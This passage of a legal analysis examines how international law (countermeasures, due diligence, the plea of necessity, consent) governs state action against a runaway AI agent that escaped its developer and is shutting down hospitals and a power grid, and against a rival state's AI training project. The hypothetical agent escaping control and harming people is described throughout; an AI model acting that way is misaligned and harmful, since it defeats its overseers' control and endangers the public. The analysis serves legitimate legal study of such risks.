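In the rival-project case, by contrast, the ministry's data centre would probably be a lawful target in a war, but the acting state has suffered no armed attack that would allow it to start one.

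## Measures short of force against a host state that fails to act

A state that shuts down foreign machines without using force does not have to prove that it is under armed attack, but it will usually still breach the host's sovereignty. The most obvious justification is that the shutdown is a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that aims to make a wrongdoing state return to its obligations. The acting state must therefore identify a wrong by the host. In the runaway-system case, a private company built the agent and no official ordered the damage, so the only possible wrong is the host government's failure to stop the damage.

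### Due diligence

*Due diligence* is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Lawyers often trace it partly to the Trail Smelter case, in which sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 because no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious damage by fumes in another state. The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for any damage the tribunal found.

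The Corfu Channel case is closer to the problem of an escaped AI system. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, but Britain could use circumstantial evidence to prove that it did.

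In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) distinguish two duties that roughly match these cases, and apply both to AI. Under the Corfu Channel duty, a state must act once it knows, or should know, that acts contrary to another state's rights are coming from its territory, even if private parties commit them. Under the no-harm duty, a state must guard against significant cross-border harm. A known risk is enough to trigger this duty, even if the activity causing the harm is lawful, and the state must take more care the worse the possible harm is.

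A "should know" standard could be very broad. Coco and Dias think a state can expect an AI system to fail when used in situations it wasn't trained for. AI agents meet such situations constantly, so on this reading the law would treat a government as knowing about nearly every accident in advance. The runaway-system case doesn't depend on this reading, because the company has admitted that it lost control and the host government has opened an investigation.

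Both duties require a state to make an effort. In a 2007 judgment on the duty to prevent genocide, the International Court of Justice said that a state need not succeed, but must use all the means reasonably available to it. A duty to succeed would make every government liable for the harm done by any hacker on its territory. The Court added that a state that did too little cannot defend itself by proving that a proper effort would have failed. The law requires less of poor states, though Coco and Dias note that they must still set up a minimal government apparatus.

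The host's best defence is that it is making an effort while following its own law and protecting the campus's other customers. Both are legitimate concerns, but neither justifies holding the hearing in four days when the acting state's grid will fail in 18 hours, or leaving the agent's outgoing traffic unblocked in the meantime. A state also cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of international law. The host may refuse to admit foreign engineers, but its own inaction is then harder to defend as reasonable. A court would probably find a breach beginning a few hours after the host knew of the attack and was able to take some simple step against it.

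It is less clear whether the host was in breach before the escape. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts mostly rejected any general duty to take preventive measures against hypothetical cyber operations. Coco and Dias expect more of states, including impact assessments, testing and continued oversight. On their view, a government that let a company build an agent for breaking into networks without any supervision may already have been in breach long before the first hospital went down.

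A host could also deny that due diligence binds states in cyberspace. Finland, France and the Netherlands have described it as an obligation. But a UN expert group in 2015 listed a similar commitment among voluntary norms, and the United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. The British objection is weaker when people are dying, because the Corfu Channel principle is not limited to any particular technology. It would be odd if a government that had to warn ships about mines could ignore software that was shutting down hospitals.

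The acting state should rely on the Corfu Channel duty rather than the no-harm duty. In Coco and Dias's account, a state breaches the no-harm duty only when harm has occurred and the state then fails to compensate the victim. If that is right, the host could put off a breach by promising to pay later, and the acting state would have no wrong to respond to while its own grid was failing.

### A duty to regulate before anything goes wrong

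In the rival-project case, no harm has occurred, so the acting state must rely on a duty that the host can breach before any harm occurs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life in human rights law creates such a duty, obliging states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely extinction is, but the paper says there is general agreement that the risk is not zero. It relies on the precautionary principle, which it considers a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences.

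The right to life is the stronger part of the argument. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. It added that the duty can extend to people abroad whose lives a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. The committee's comments do not bind states, and several governments reject extending the duty that far. But a danger to everyone on earth would also threaten the host's own population, so the argument does not depend on that extension.

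The precautionary principle has a less certain status. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law, which implies that it was not yet customary law. The principle also does not specify which precautions a state must take. A host state that required safety tests and licences could say that it had complied, even if the acting state thought that only a halt to training would be safe.

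Timing is a bigger obstacle because, under the general rule in the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A duty to prevent human extinction would therefore be breached too late for any state to respond. Druzin and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing for a duty to regulate, which a state can breach by having no regulation at all. International law already contains duties that a state can breach without harm occurring. In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached a treaty by failing to notify Argentina properly before authorising mills on their shared river, although Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. But the Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the completed mill.

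An acting state in the rival-project case would probably face the same limit. Even if the host had breached a duty to regulate, a countermeasure would have to push it towards regulating, and sabotaging the training run does not obviously do that. Because the acting state has a similar project, it would also have to show that its own rules met the standard. The argument is useful for demanding safety rules and inspections from every government with such a project, but it is a poor basis for disabling one of those projects within 72 hours.

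### When a state's AI intrudes by accident

The wrong might be more direct if the host state itself, rather than a private company, deployed the agent. The acting state would then not need to rely on a breach of due diligence, provided that an unintended intrusion can violate sovereignty. Van Benthem, who raised this question in EJIL: Talk! in October 2026, notes that the year's incidents with escaped AI agents all involved companies, or companies and a government, but thinks similar ones might soon arise between states.

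There is a good case for liability without intent. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of fault, so whether fault is needed depends on the particular rule. A military aircraft that strays over a border because of a broken instrument has still entered foreign airspace without permission. Ireland's official position is that whether a cyber operation is a violation depends on its nature and consequences, and it lists physical damage, functional impairment and interference with data. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) argues that the law can hardly depend on reconstructing intentions when even the developers may not understand why a system acted as it did.

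Intent may matter more for the other form of violation, interference with governmental functions. Software can damage a server by accident, but it is harder to see how a state could take over another state's policing by accident. A state could also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach made unavoidable by an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control. This defense fails if the state assumed the risk, as a government arguably does when it releases an agent whose behavior it cannot predict.

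The risk that stray AI agents would give states endless grounds for retaliation is smaller with measures short of force than with self-defence, because once a state switches off its agent and pays for the damage, the victim state has no further claim to enforce.

The attack by the company's agent is not attributable to any state, so the host is not responsible for it. The acting state therefore has to rely on the host's failure to act. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, identifies such a failure as the only basis for countermeasures when a private actor's attack cannot be traced to a state.

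### The conditions for a countermeasure

A state harmed by another state's lack of diligence is still limited in how it may respond. About three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The International Court of Justice held that this violated Albanian sovereignty and treated Albania's failures only as extenuating circumstances. The modern rules, in Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility, allow injured states to do more, but under strict conditions.

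The first condition is that the target state has committed a prior wrong, and an honest belief that it did is not enough. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view turns out to be mistaken. If a court later found that the host's four-day wait had been reasonable, the shutdown would be wrongful.

A countermeasure must also aim to make the wrongdoer comply. The better view is that a remote shutdown can meet this requirement if it is a lockout that the acting state promises to lift once the host isolates the machines. The Commission describes countermeasures as a way to procure "cessation and reparation", and such a lockout stops the harm and gives the host a reason to act. One could object that hackers who delete an escaped agent are doing the host's job for it, not putting pressure on it as freezing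 its bank accounts would, and that this is self-help and not a countermeasure. A secret deletion fits the purpose less well than a conditional lockout, since a government cannot respond to pressure it does not know about.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the host state to comply, announce its decision to act and offer to negotiate, though it can do all this in one message. Article 52 makes an exception for "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights". The drafters were thinking of a state that empties its foreign bank accounts as soon as it receives a warning. A fair modern equivalent is a host state that, once warned, closes the security hole that the injured state's hackers depend on. The exception removes the duty to give notice and offer talks, but the injured state must still call on the host to comply. However, some governments,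 including the British, deny that a state must always give warning before responding to a covert cyber intrusion.

The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. Self-defence works differently, because there the usual question is how much force would stop the attack. Two cases show how loosely, and how strictly, judges may apply the test:

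- In 1978 France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to suspend all of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this, although it would have cost the French side more, because an important principle of aviation policy was also at stake.
- In 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken its treaty, but found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that both countries depended on.

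The deaths and blackouts in the runaway-system case are grave enough to support a serious response, but the host can object that it did not cause all of them. Its wrong is a failure to act, so the acting state should count mainly the harm that occurred after the host could have intervened. A campus shared by thousands of businesses is also like the Danube in that many outsiders rely on it, and a total shutdown would deprive them of it.

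The injured state must, as far as possible, choose measures that let it resume performing its obligations later. The measures need not always be reversible, but the Commission's reasoning excludes inflicting irreparable damage as punishment. The injured state must end the measures once the wrongdoer has stopped and made reparation. It must suspend them if the wrong has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

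Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or breach other peremptory norms. It also protects embassies and their documents, so the acting state could not break into the host's diplomatic computers. In the Oil Platforms case, Judge Simma argued that states may answer smaller military attacks with proportionate military measures. His view remains a minority one, and it concerned hostile military action rather than a host state's negligence.

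### Help from another state

The acting state may want an ally with better hackers to carry out the shutdown. Article 54 leaves open whether states that have not been wronged may take countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission called state practice on this "embryonic". Western governments suspended Polish and Soviet airlines' landing rights after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, and several European states banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 despite aviation treaties. But in such cases some governments justified breaking their treaties on legal grounds other than countermeasures, or on moral and political grounds. In a much larger example, the United States, the European Union and others have frozen Russian central bank reserves since 2022, though not all of them have called it a countermeasure.

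States disagree about whether a state that is not directly injured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to support one that is. Estonia said in 2019 that it may, France rejected this the same year, and Canada has said that there is not enough state practice to permit it. The runaway-system case is difficult even under Estonia's view, because the strongest argument for outside help concerns duties that a state owes to the whole world, such as the ban on genocide, while the host's duty to stop the attack is owed mainly to the country under attack.

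The ally would take less legal risk if it gave the acting state tools and advice and let that state's officials carry out the lockout. If the lockout were a lawful countermeasure, the ally would be helping with a lawful act. If the ally's hackers entered the campus themselves, the ally would breach its own duty to the host and need its own justification.

If Druzin and colleagues are right that states have a duty to prevent human extinction, that duty is a better candidate for one owed to the whole world. Any state might then claim to enforce it, including a rival that mainly wanted to slow a competitor down. That is a good reason to be cautious about combining a new duty with a disputed right to enforce it.

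### The runaway system, hour by hour

With 18 hours left, the acting state has asked the host to switch the agent off, but a friendly request may not count as a legal demand. The acting state should now send a legal demand that identifies the host's duty, describes the harm and proposes a specific step, such as blocking all outgoing traffic from the infected machines. It can announce the countermeasure and offer talks by telephone in the same message. Meanwhile, it can block the campus's traffic on its own networks, which needs no justification.

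Suppose the acting state's hackers need six hours and it gives the host four hours to respond. If the host does nothing, the operation can begin with 14 hours left before the grid is due to fail and finish with eight to spare. Waiting until six hours were left would be easier to defend as a last resort, but the operation would then finish just as the failure was due. The law of countermeasures does not require a state to wait until the last possible moment. If the host blocks the traffic while the hackers are still at work, they must stop, even if the acting state would prefer to finish.

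The choice of shutdown matters at least as much as the hour.

| Remote measure | Would it qualify? | What the acting state must restore |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outgoing traffic from the infected machines | Yes, if the host has breached its duty | The original network settings |
| Freezing the infected machines | Probably | The owners' access, once the host can isolate the agent |
| Deleting the agent | Probably, if no owner loses data and the host knows about it | Normal service; it should also keep a copy of the agent and the logs for investigators |
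| Freezing the whole campus | Doubtful, and no if patients or emergency services would foreseeably suffer | Everyone's access, though lost business is gone for good |
| Disabling the cooling until the chips burn out | No, because this is force | Restoration would not make it lawful |

The first two options require somebody to know which machines are infected. If nobody does, the acting state might have to cut the whole campus off from the internet for a few hours. That would hurt many businesses but destroy nothing, and it could still be proportionate if the acting state first checked whether hospitals or other vital services relied on the campus. After any of these operations, the acting state should also remove the hidden access it used, because keeping it for future spying would not help make the host comply.

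The hackers' initial break-in at the campus may need a separate legal justification. If it happened months earlier, to prepare for emergencies, it could not have been a countermeasure, because the host had not yet failed in any duty. A government that accepts the British view of sovereignty may not need to justify it.

### The third state has done nothing wrong

In the third-state case, the acting state has no prior wrong to respond to. The third state is already helping, and its technicians need two days because they cannot simply switch off a building that runs emergency calls. Due diligence requires a reasonable effort, which the third state is making. Treating that effort as a breach because it would finish too late would turn the duty into a guarantee of results.

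A countermeasure excuses a breach only in relation to the state that committed the wrong, as both the Commission and *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* explain. The host's wrong therefore does not excuse the breach of a duty owed to a third state. A third state that only loses trade because the company's campus is offline has no complaint unless the acting state owed it a specific duty. But if the acting state's hackers freeze machines on the third state's territory, they breach a duty to that state, even if the operation against the campus is justified. The essay warns that this is a common danger of hacking back, because networks in different countries depend on each other.

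If the third state's technicians identified the infected machines early in the 12 hours and its government then refused to disconnect them, the refusal might be a breach, because the state would have the knowledge and the means to act. Before such a refusal, the acting state would need the third state's consent or have to rely on the plea of necessity, which does not require anyone to have done wrong.

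## The plea of necessity when no one has attacked

The third state's innocence rules out countermeasures against it, but a state that infringes its rights can still plead necessity. The state making the plea does not have to show that anyone attacked it or that a government was behind the danger, which could be an earthquake. The plea therefore fits a runaway AI system better than self-defence or countermeasures do, because such a system may have no attacker behind it.

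Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, illustrates the advantage of pleading necessity with an invented emergency in Norway. The operators of a North Sea gas pipeline notice pressure swings that will probably burst the pipe within hours. Security specialists find malicious software in the control system and trace it to a server near Moscow. They could destroy the server remotely, but they cannot tell who owns it. If Norway relied on necessity, it would not have to prove that Russia had ordered the operation, or even that Russia had failed to take reasonable care. The same would be true in the runaway-system case, where no government is behind the attack.

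A state can plead necessity even against a state that has done nothing wrong, so the plea is easy to abuse. In August 1914, as German troops invaded Belgium and Luxembourg, the German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. When the International Law Commission was drafting its articles in the 1990s, the United Kingdom warned that the plea would be open to very serious abuse.

### The conditions in Article 25

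The Commission therefore worded Article 25 as a prohibition with narrow exceptions. A state may not plead necessity unless:

- its act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril; and
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the duty, or of the international community as a whole.

Even then, the plea fails if the duty in question excludes a plea of necessity, as duties under some treaties on the conduct of war do, or if the state has contributed to the danger. The state must meet all these conditions, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has.

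Courts usually treat Article 25 as customary law. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, doubts that it was customary law when the Commission completed it in 2001. In the older cases, he argues, necessity could excuse a state only if its existence was at stake. In 1912 a tribunal rejected the Ottoman Empire's excuse for paying a war indemnity to Russia late, because finding six million francs would not have endangered the empire's survival. No one in those cases weighed one state's interests against another's, as Article 25 requires. Sloane also finds the authorities circular. In 1997 the International Court of Justice declared the plea part of customary law, citing only the Commission's draft, and the Commission then cited the Court.

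The history supports him, but his doubt now matters less in practice because governments have begun to endorse the article for emergencies much like the runaway-system case.

### What governments have said about cyber emergencies

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects eight national positions from 2019 to 2024. Five of them show the range.

| State | Year | Position on necessity in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
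| Netherlands | 2019 | The electricity grid, water supply and banking system are essential interests. The damage need not be physical or have happened yet, but it must be imminent and objectively verifiable. |
| Germany | 2021 | Article 25 reflects customary law. Protecting citizens from serious physical harm is always an essential interest, and protecting certain critical infrastructure may be. A state may act before it knows where an operation came from, but should keep trying to find out. |
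| Japan | 2021 | A state may plead necessity if it meets the conditions of Article 25. |
| Norway | 2021 | A state may, under certain conditions, disrupt a wrongful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. |
| Sweden | 2022 | The plea applies to cyber operations but will rarely succeed. |

France, Switzerland and the Czech Republic also accept the plea in principle. Under these positions, the hospitals and the power grid in the runaway-system case are plainly essential interests, and control of nuclear forces in the rival-project case surely is too. A government cannot make an interest essential just by calling it essential, and Germany warns against assuming too quickly that an interest qualifies.

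Norway's position comes closest to the third-state case, though its example is an "internationally wrongful" operation. Only states and some international organisations can commit an internationally wrongful act, and no state is behind the runaway agent. Norway probably did not mean the example as a limit, since it also told the UN that the operation need not be attributable to any state.

Eight governments, seven of them European, do not represent states generally, and their statements covered only what they might do. In 2017 *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* reported no known case of a state invoking necessity in response to a cyber incident. The statements still carry some weight, because a government that publishes such a position has to expect others to rely on it.

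### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

The incident most like a runaway AI system is the wreck of the Torrey Canyon, an oil tanker registered in Liberia. In March 1967 it ran onto rocks off Cornwall, just outside British territorial waters, and began to spill oil. After attempts to contain the spill failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The British government offered no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. Neither the ship's owner nor any government protested.

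Britain destroyed somebody's property because the property itself had become dangerous, although nobody had attacked Britain and Liberia was not to blame. The acting state wants to do roughly the same to the runaway agent.

Sloane is sceptical of the Torrey Canyon precedent. Britain never pleaded necessity, so other governments had no such plea to accept. They also hurried to conclude a treaty on oil spills, which suggests to him that they did not want to let the next threatened state decide for itself. The wreck lay outside any state's territory and nobody else was using it, whereas the company's campus stands on the host's soil and several thousand businesses depend on it. The case is decent evidence that a state may destroy a blameless foreigner's dangerous object, but poor evidence that it may cross a border to do so.

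### A danger that experts dispute

The Danube dam dispute between Hungary and Slovakia is also the leading case on necessity. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the plea excused Hungary for stopping work on the dams in 1989. Hungary said the project threatened its environment, including Budapest's drinking water.

The Court readily accepted that this was an essential interest. Both sides had filed many scientific studies, and the judges declined to say which were better. They found that the dangers were mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain. They held that serious uncertainty could not by itself prove that a peril existed.

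The Court was less strict about timing. A distant peril may be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. According to the Commission's commentary, some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

Much of the expert disagreement about AI defeats the plea because it concerns whether a given system would do serious harm at all. If experts agreed that a system would escape and attack power grids, and disagreed only about whether this would take a month or a year, the Court's reasoning would not rule out the plea. A government that fears a foreign project therefore needs evidence about that particular system, and a survey of expert opinion about AI in general is not enough. Suppose its spies obtained a half-trained copy, its engineers tested it in a sealed laboratory, and it broke into a replica of the national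 grid in 19 of 20 trials. Sceptics could still object that the laboratory was unrealistic, but the government would have more than apprehension to support its plea.

The plea of necessity is easier to use than self-defence in one respect, because it also covers accidents. In the ten-day version of the rival-project case, a state pleading necessity can count the whole 20 per cent chance of harm, most of which comes from an accidental escape. But a 20 per cent chance falls far short of the requirement that the harm be certain and inevitable.

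*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* discusses Caroline Foster's proposal to apply the imminence test less strictly when the doubt is scientific than when the harm depends on what a person decides to do. Under this proposal, a state could more easily justify acting against an AI system that might escape than against a government that might order an attack. The essay cautions against applying the idea to unexplained code in a network, because the code may be there only to spy, and a state that treated it as an imminent peril could start a needless conflict. This objection is sound when a state is acting on suspicion, but it has little force when an AI agent has already shut down 30 hospitals.

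### Whether the act is the only way

Most pleas of necessity have failed because the state had another option. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly to protect Budapest's water supply, but it could have treated the river water instead, though at high expense. In its 2004 opinion on the wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice was not convinced that building along the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel. A tribunal hearing a claim over Argentina's financial crisis remarked that there are always many ways to deal with such a crisis, but that reasoning would make the plea almost useless.

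Lahmann reports two criticisms that Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel make of this case law. The first is that a large crisis needs several measures at once, so no single measure is ever the only way to deal with it. The second is that judges know how events turned out and can nearly always find an alternative that nobody saw at the time. Lahmann takes the danger of hindsight seriously but thinks the first problem rarely arises in cyberspace, because an incident there usually has one source.

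That assumption fails for software that copies itself. If the agent runs both on the company's campus and in the third state, shutting down one site would not stop the attack, so neither shutdown by itself is the only way to save the grid. A court would have to judge the operation as a whole, as Paddeu and Waibel recommend for economic crises. This helps the acting state but also requires it to have a legal basis for every site it must disable.

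Lahmann proposes that governments write a staged emergency plan in advance, to limit both abuse of the plea and unfair judgment in hindsight. The state would first disconnect its own networks, repair the weakness and restore backups. It would then normally notify the state where the operation originates before breaking into foreign systems. Under the proposal, a court should give a state that followed its plan the benefit of the doubt, even if later analysis showed that a milder step would have worked.

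This would suit AI emergencies, in which officials may have only hours to choose. But the benefit of the doubt should depend on the quality of the plan, because a government could easily write one that calls for action against foreign servers as its second step.

### Harm to another state's essential interests

The next condition has two possible readings. Its wording rules out any act that would seriously impair another affected state's essential interest, however much the acting state stands to lose. The Commission's commentary instead describes a balancing test, in which the interest the acting state seeks to protect must outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment.

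The two readings give different results when both sides face grave harm. Suppose freezing a data centre would leave three million people without emergency calls for a night but save ten million others from a week without heating in winter. The balancing reading might permit the freeze, but the ceiling reading would not. The Dutch, Czech and French statements follow the wording of the article, which sets a ceiling. Theirs is the better reading, because a balance measured in people would nearly always favour a large country over a small one.

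Sloane traces the balancing idea to domestic criminal law, where some legal systems let a person break the law to avoid a greater evil. He is uneasy about applying it in international law, where there is often no court to check the comparison and no agreed ranking of the values being compared. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* also finds little state practice behind the balancing condition. It concludes that as long as the condition's status is in doubt, a state can more easily act in the name of necessity without properly considering how its actions affect others.

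### A state that contributed to the danger

A state cannot plead necessity if its contribution to the danger was substantial, rather than minor or incidental. Hungary's plea failed on this ground as well, because the Court held that it had helped to bring about the situation "by act or omission". Hungary had signed the treaty for the dams knowing roughly what they would involve. Early in 1989 it asked for faster work, then suspended the project about three months later.

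The words "or omission" raise a problem for any victim of a cyberattack, since most attacks exploit a weakness that somebody could have fixed. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017) takes the view that merely failing to protect one's own systems does not bar the plea. Lahmann finds the reasons for this unclear. The UN General Assembly called on states to protect critical information systems as early as 2004, and a UN expert group repeated the call in 2015. Lahmann thinks a court should at least consider whether a government protected its systems.

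He would also require some fault, such as negligence, because otherwise poor countries would lose the plea just because they lacked money. This is a sensible compromise. If the agent in the runaway-system case got into the hospitals through a flaw nobody knew about, the acting state did not contribute to the danger. Its plea would be much weaker if its health ministry had ignored warnings about the flaw for two years.

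### The Tallinn Manual's looser wording

Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual*'s second edition restates the plea for cyber operations. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* criticises it for making necessity look easier to invoke than it is. Rule 26 begins with what a state may do, rather than with what it may not do, as Article 25 does. Its text also omits two conditions, the protection of other states' essential interests and the bar on states that contributed to the danger. The experts kept both in the manual's commentary, but an official who reads only the rule in an emergency will not find them.

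The commentary also treats a peril as imminent when the window for acting against it is about to close. This is the last-window test without Brandis's requirement of a committed attacker, since necessity may involve no attacker. In the rival-project case, the acting state could therefore call the danger imminent because the training is about to end, without knowing what the finished system will do. It would still have to prove that the danger was grave and real. The essay notes that acting early makes it harder to prove this and to show that there was no other way to avert the danger.

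As a remedy, the essay suggests that states agree on duties to consult, notify and exchange information before one of them acts on a plea of necessity. These duties would be useful in the third-state case, where the two governments are already talking.

### Whether necessity can excuse force

Lawyers disagree most about whether the plea can ever excuse a use of force such as an air strike. If the whole ban on force is a peremptory norm, Article 26 rules the plea out, and *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* takes this view.

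Sloane reaches the same result with a second argument. The law on force has its own necessity requirement, as part of the right of self-defence. If a state could fail that test and then plead Article 25, it would get "two bites at the apple". The Commission's commentary supports him, explaining that Article 25 is not meant for conduct that other rules already regulate and giving the use of force as an example.

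The opposing argument is that only the ban on aggression, the gravest kind of unlawful force, is peremptory, so necessity could excuse a lesser use of force. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's early work on the plea, raised this possibility in 1980 for limited incursions, including those meant to remove a source of danger before it spread across a border. A runaway AI system is a good modern example of such a danger.

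Even the narrower reading of Article 26 would do little to excuse an air strike, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombarding another state's territory. The definition does let the Security Council decide that an incident was not grave enough to qualify. The narrower reading would be more useful to a state that had cut a cable or burned out a few racks of chips.

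Belgium, which Germany had invaded in the name of necessity in 1914, pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice in May 1999. Yugoslavia had sued it and nine other NATO members over their bombing campaign to stop atrocities in Kosovo. Belgium first argued that the campaign was lawful because Security Council resolutions supported it and it was a humanitarian intervention. It pleaded necessity in case the judges disagreed. Belgium said the peril was a humanitarian catastrophe that the Council had described as impending, and the higher values at stake were the right to life, other peremptory norms and the security of the region. It argued that the bombing was proportionate because it was aimed only at the Yugoslav war machine.

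Belgium's plea is the clearest modern attempt by a state to excuse force as a necessity, but it has gaps. Its definition of necessity left out the requirement that the act be the only way to avert the peril. Belgium also did not discuss the harm to Yugoslavia's essential interests or explain why one peremptory norm should give way to another. Sloane objects that the ban on force and the ban on atrocities cannot be measured on a single scale. He goes slightly too far in writing that Belgium conceded a breach of the UN Charter, since its lawyer assumed one only for the sake of argument. The Court never ruled on the plea because, according to *Legality Of Use Of Force* (2008), it decided unanimously in December 2004 that it had no jurisdiction over the cases.

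A state that bombed an AI project would have less evidence to support a plea of necessity than Belgium had. Belgium could cite three Security Council resolutions on the situation in Kosovo, while the acting state in the rival-project case has only the assessments of its own analysts, who disagree with one another.

Vidmar, in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*, makes the fullest argument for allowing the plea. He starts with the example of a driver who speeds to a hospital. The law could permit speeding in emergencies, or keep the speed limit and excuse the driver afterwards. He prefers the excuse, because express permission would encourage more people to speed.

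He treats force in the same way. In his view, international law gives states no right to strike first or to use force in self-defence against private attackers. Both acts are illegal, but in extreme circumstances necessity may relieve the state of responsibility afterwards. He counts the *Caroline* raid as an early example. On this view, a state that bombed the campus in the runaway-system case could admit that it had broken the law and ask others to excuse it.

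Vidmar's approach would do less damage to the ban on force, because a government would have to admit breaking it and explain why, instead of stretching self-defence to cover its act. But Vidmar does not deal with Article 26, which would rule out the plea if the ban is peremptory. Governments also seem unlikely to make such an admission when they can claim self-defence instead, as the United States and Israel did over Iran.

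Under current law, the stronger argument is that necessity does not excuse force, at least for an air strike. France's position on cyber emergencies supports this view, since it requires measures taken out of necessity to be peaceful. The plea is therefore most useful for remote operations that breach a legal duty without amounting to force.

### The runaway system

In the runaway-system case, the shutdown could not be a countermeasure if a court found that the host had broken no duty, but the acting state could plead necessity in the alternative, as Belgium did.

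The peril is clear because the grid is due to fail in 18 hours. The hardest condition to meet is that the act be the only way to prevent that failure. The plea would probably excuse freezing the infected machines if the grid would still fail after the acting state had used its defences at home and told the host state which machines to isolate.

Necessity would be much less likely to excuse freezing the whole campus. The acting state may do no more than the danger requires, and it may not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state. A three-day outage could do so if a hospital group in the host state keeps its patient records on the campus. The excuse would also end as soon as the host isolated the agent.

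### The third state

In the third-state case, necessity can cover action that no other ground can, because it does not require the third state to have done anything wrong. But freezing the whole building would disable that state's emergency call system, and so seriously impair an essential interest of a country that is trying to help. If the condition against such impairment is an absolute limit, the plea fails. Even if the condition allows the two states' interests to be balanced, the acting state would need strong evidence that the blackout it wants to prevent would be far worse than the loss of emergency calls.

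The case would be different if someone could find the copies of the agent and delete only those. Suppose that with seven hours left, engineers in the acting state recognise the copies by their traffic and produce a list of 60 machines, none of which handles emergency calls or payments. The acting state should give the list to the third state's technicians, because cooperation is a lawful alternative and would probably be faster. If the third state disconnects the machines itself, or agrees to let the foreign engineers do it, the acting state does not need to plead necessity.

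Suppose instead that the third state wants until morning to check the list, but the grid will fail at midnight. The acting state would then have a good claim to be excused if its hackers froze the 60 machines against the third state's wishes. The hackers would need to leave everything else running and restore the machines once technicians had removed the agent. The acting state would also need to be able to stop the copies on the campus in time, because otherwise freezing the machines would infringe an innocent country's sovereignty without saving the grid. Even if excused, the acting state might still have to pay for the damage.

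### The rival project, and a state that has raced

In the rival-project case, the plea fails even for a remote lockout that damages nothing. The interest at stake could hardly be more essential, but the analysts are divided in their forecast, so the danger is closer to the uncertain harm Hungary feared on the Danube than to oil drifting towards a beach. The acting state also still has peaceful steps to try, which counts against the plea as it does against a claim of self-defence. The host could add that national defence is an essential interest too, although that would be hard to reconcile with its claim that the project is peaceful research.

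The acting state's own AI project may also weaken its plea. Merely having a project probably does not count as contributing to the danger, since the host's system would be just as dangerous without it. The acting state is more likely to have contributed if it started the race, ordered its laboratories to cut safety testing to stay ahead, and rejected the host's offer of a joint pause, and the host then rushed its own system to catch up.

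The acting state would reply that the host's ministry made its own decisions, and that a rival's haste did not force it to be reckless. This reply has some merit, because nearly every danger between competitors has causes on both sides, and competitors could almost never plead necessity if every contribution counted. Still, refusing the pause helped create the danger that the acting state now says it can avert only by sabotage. Hungary lost partly because it had pressed for faster work on the dams it later called dangerous. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to a state that had pushed its rival to race faster.

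The same bar could apply in the runaway-system case. If the acting state's defence ministry had paid the company to make the agent better at breaking into networks and urged it to skip containment tests, the state would have contributed directly to the attack on its own hospitals. It could then no longer rely on Article 25 to excuse the shutdown, even though its patients would be in just as much danger.

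## Permission given in advance by consent, treaty or the Security Council

A state with valid permission to shut down an AI system breaches no duty by doing so, so it needs no excuse, even if it helped create the danger. The permission can come from the host state at the time, from a treaty the host joined earlier, or from the UN Security Council.

### The host state's consent

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful towards the state that gave it, as long as the act stays within that consent. States rely on this rule every day, for example when one lets another's aircraft cross its airspace.

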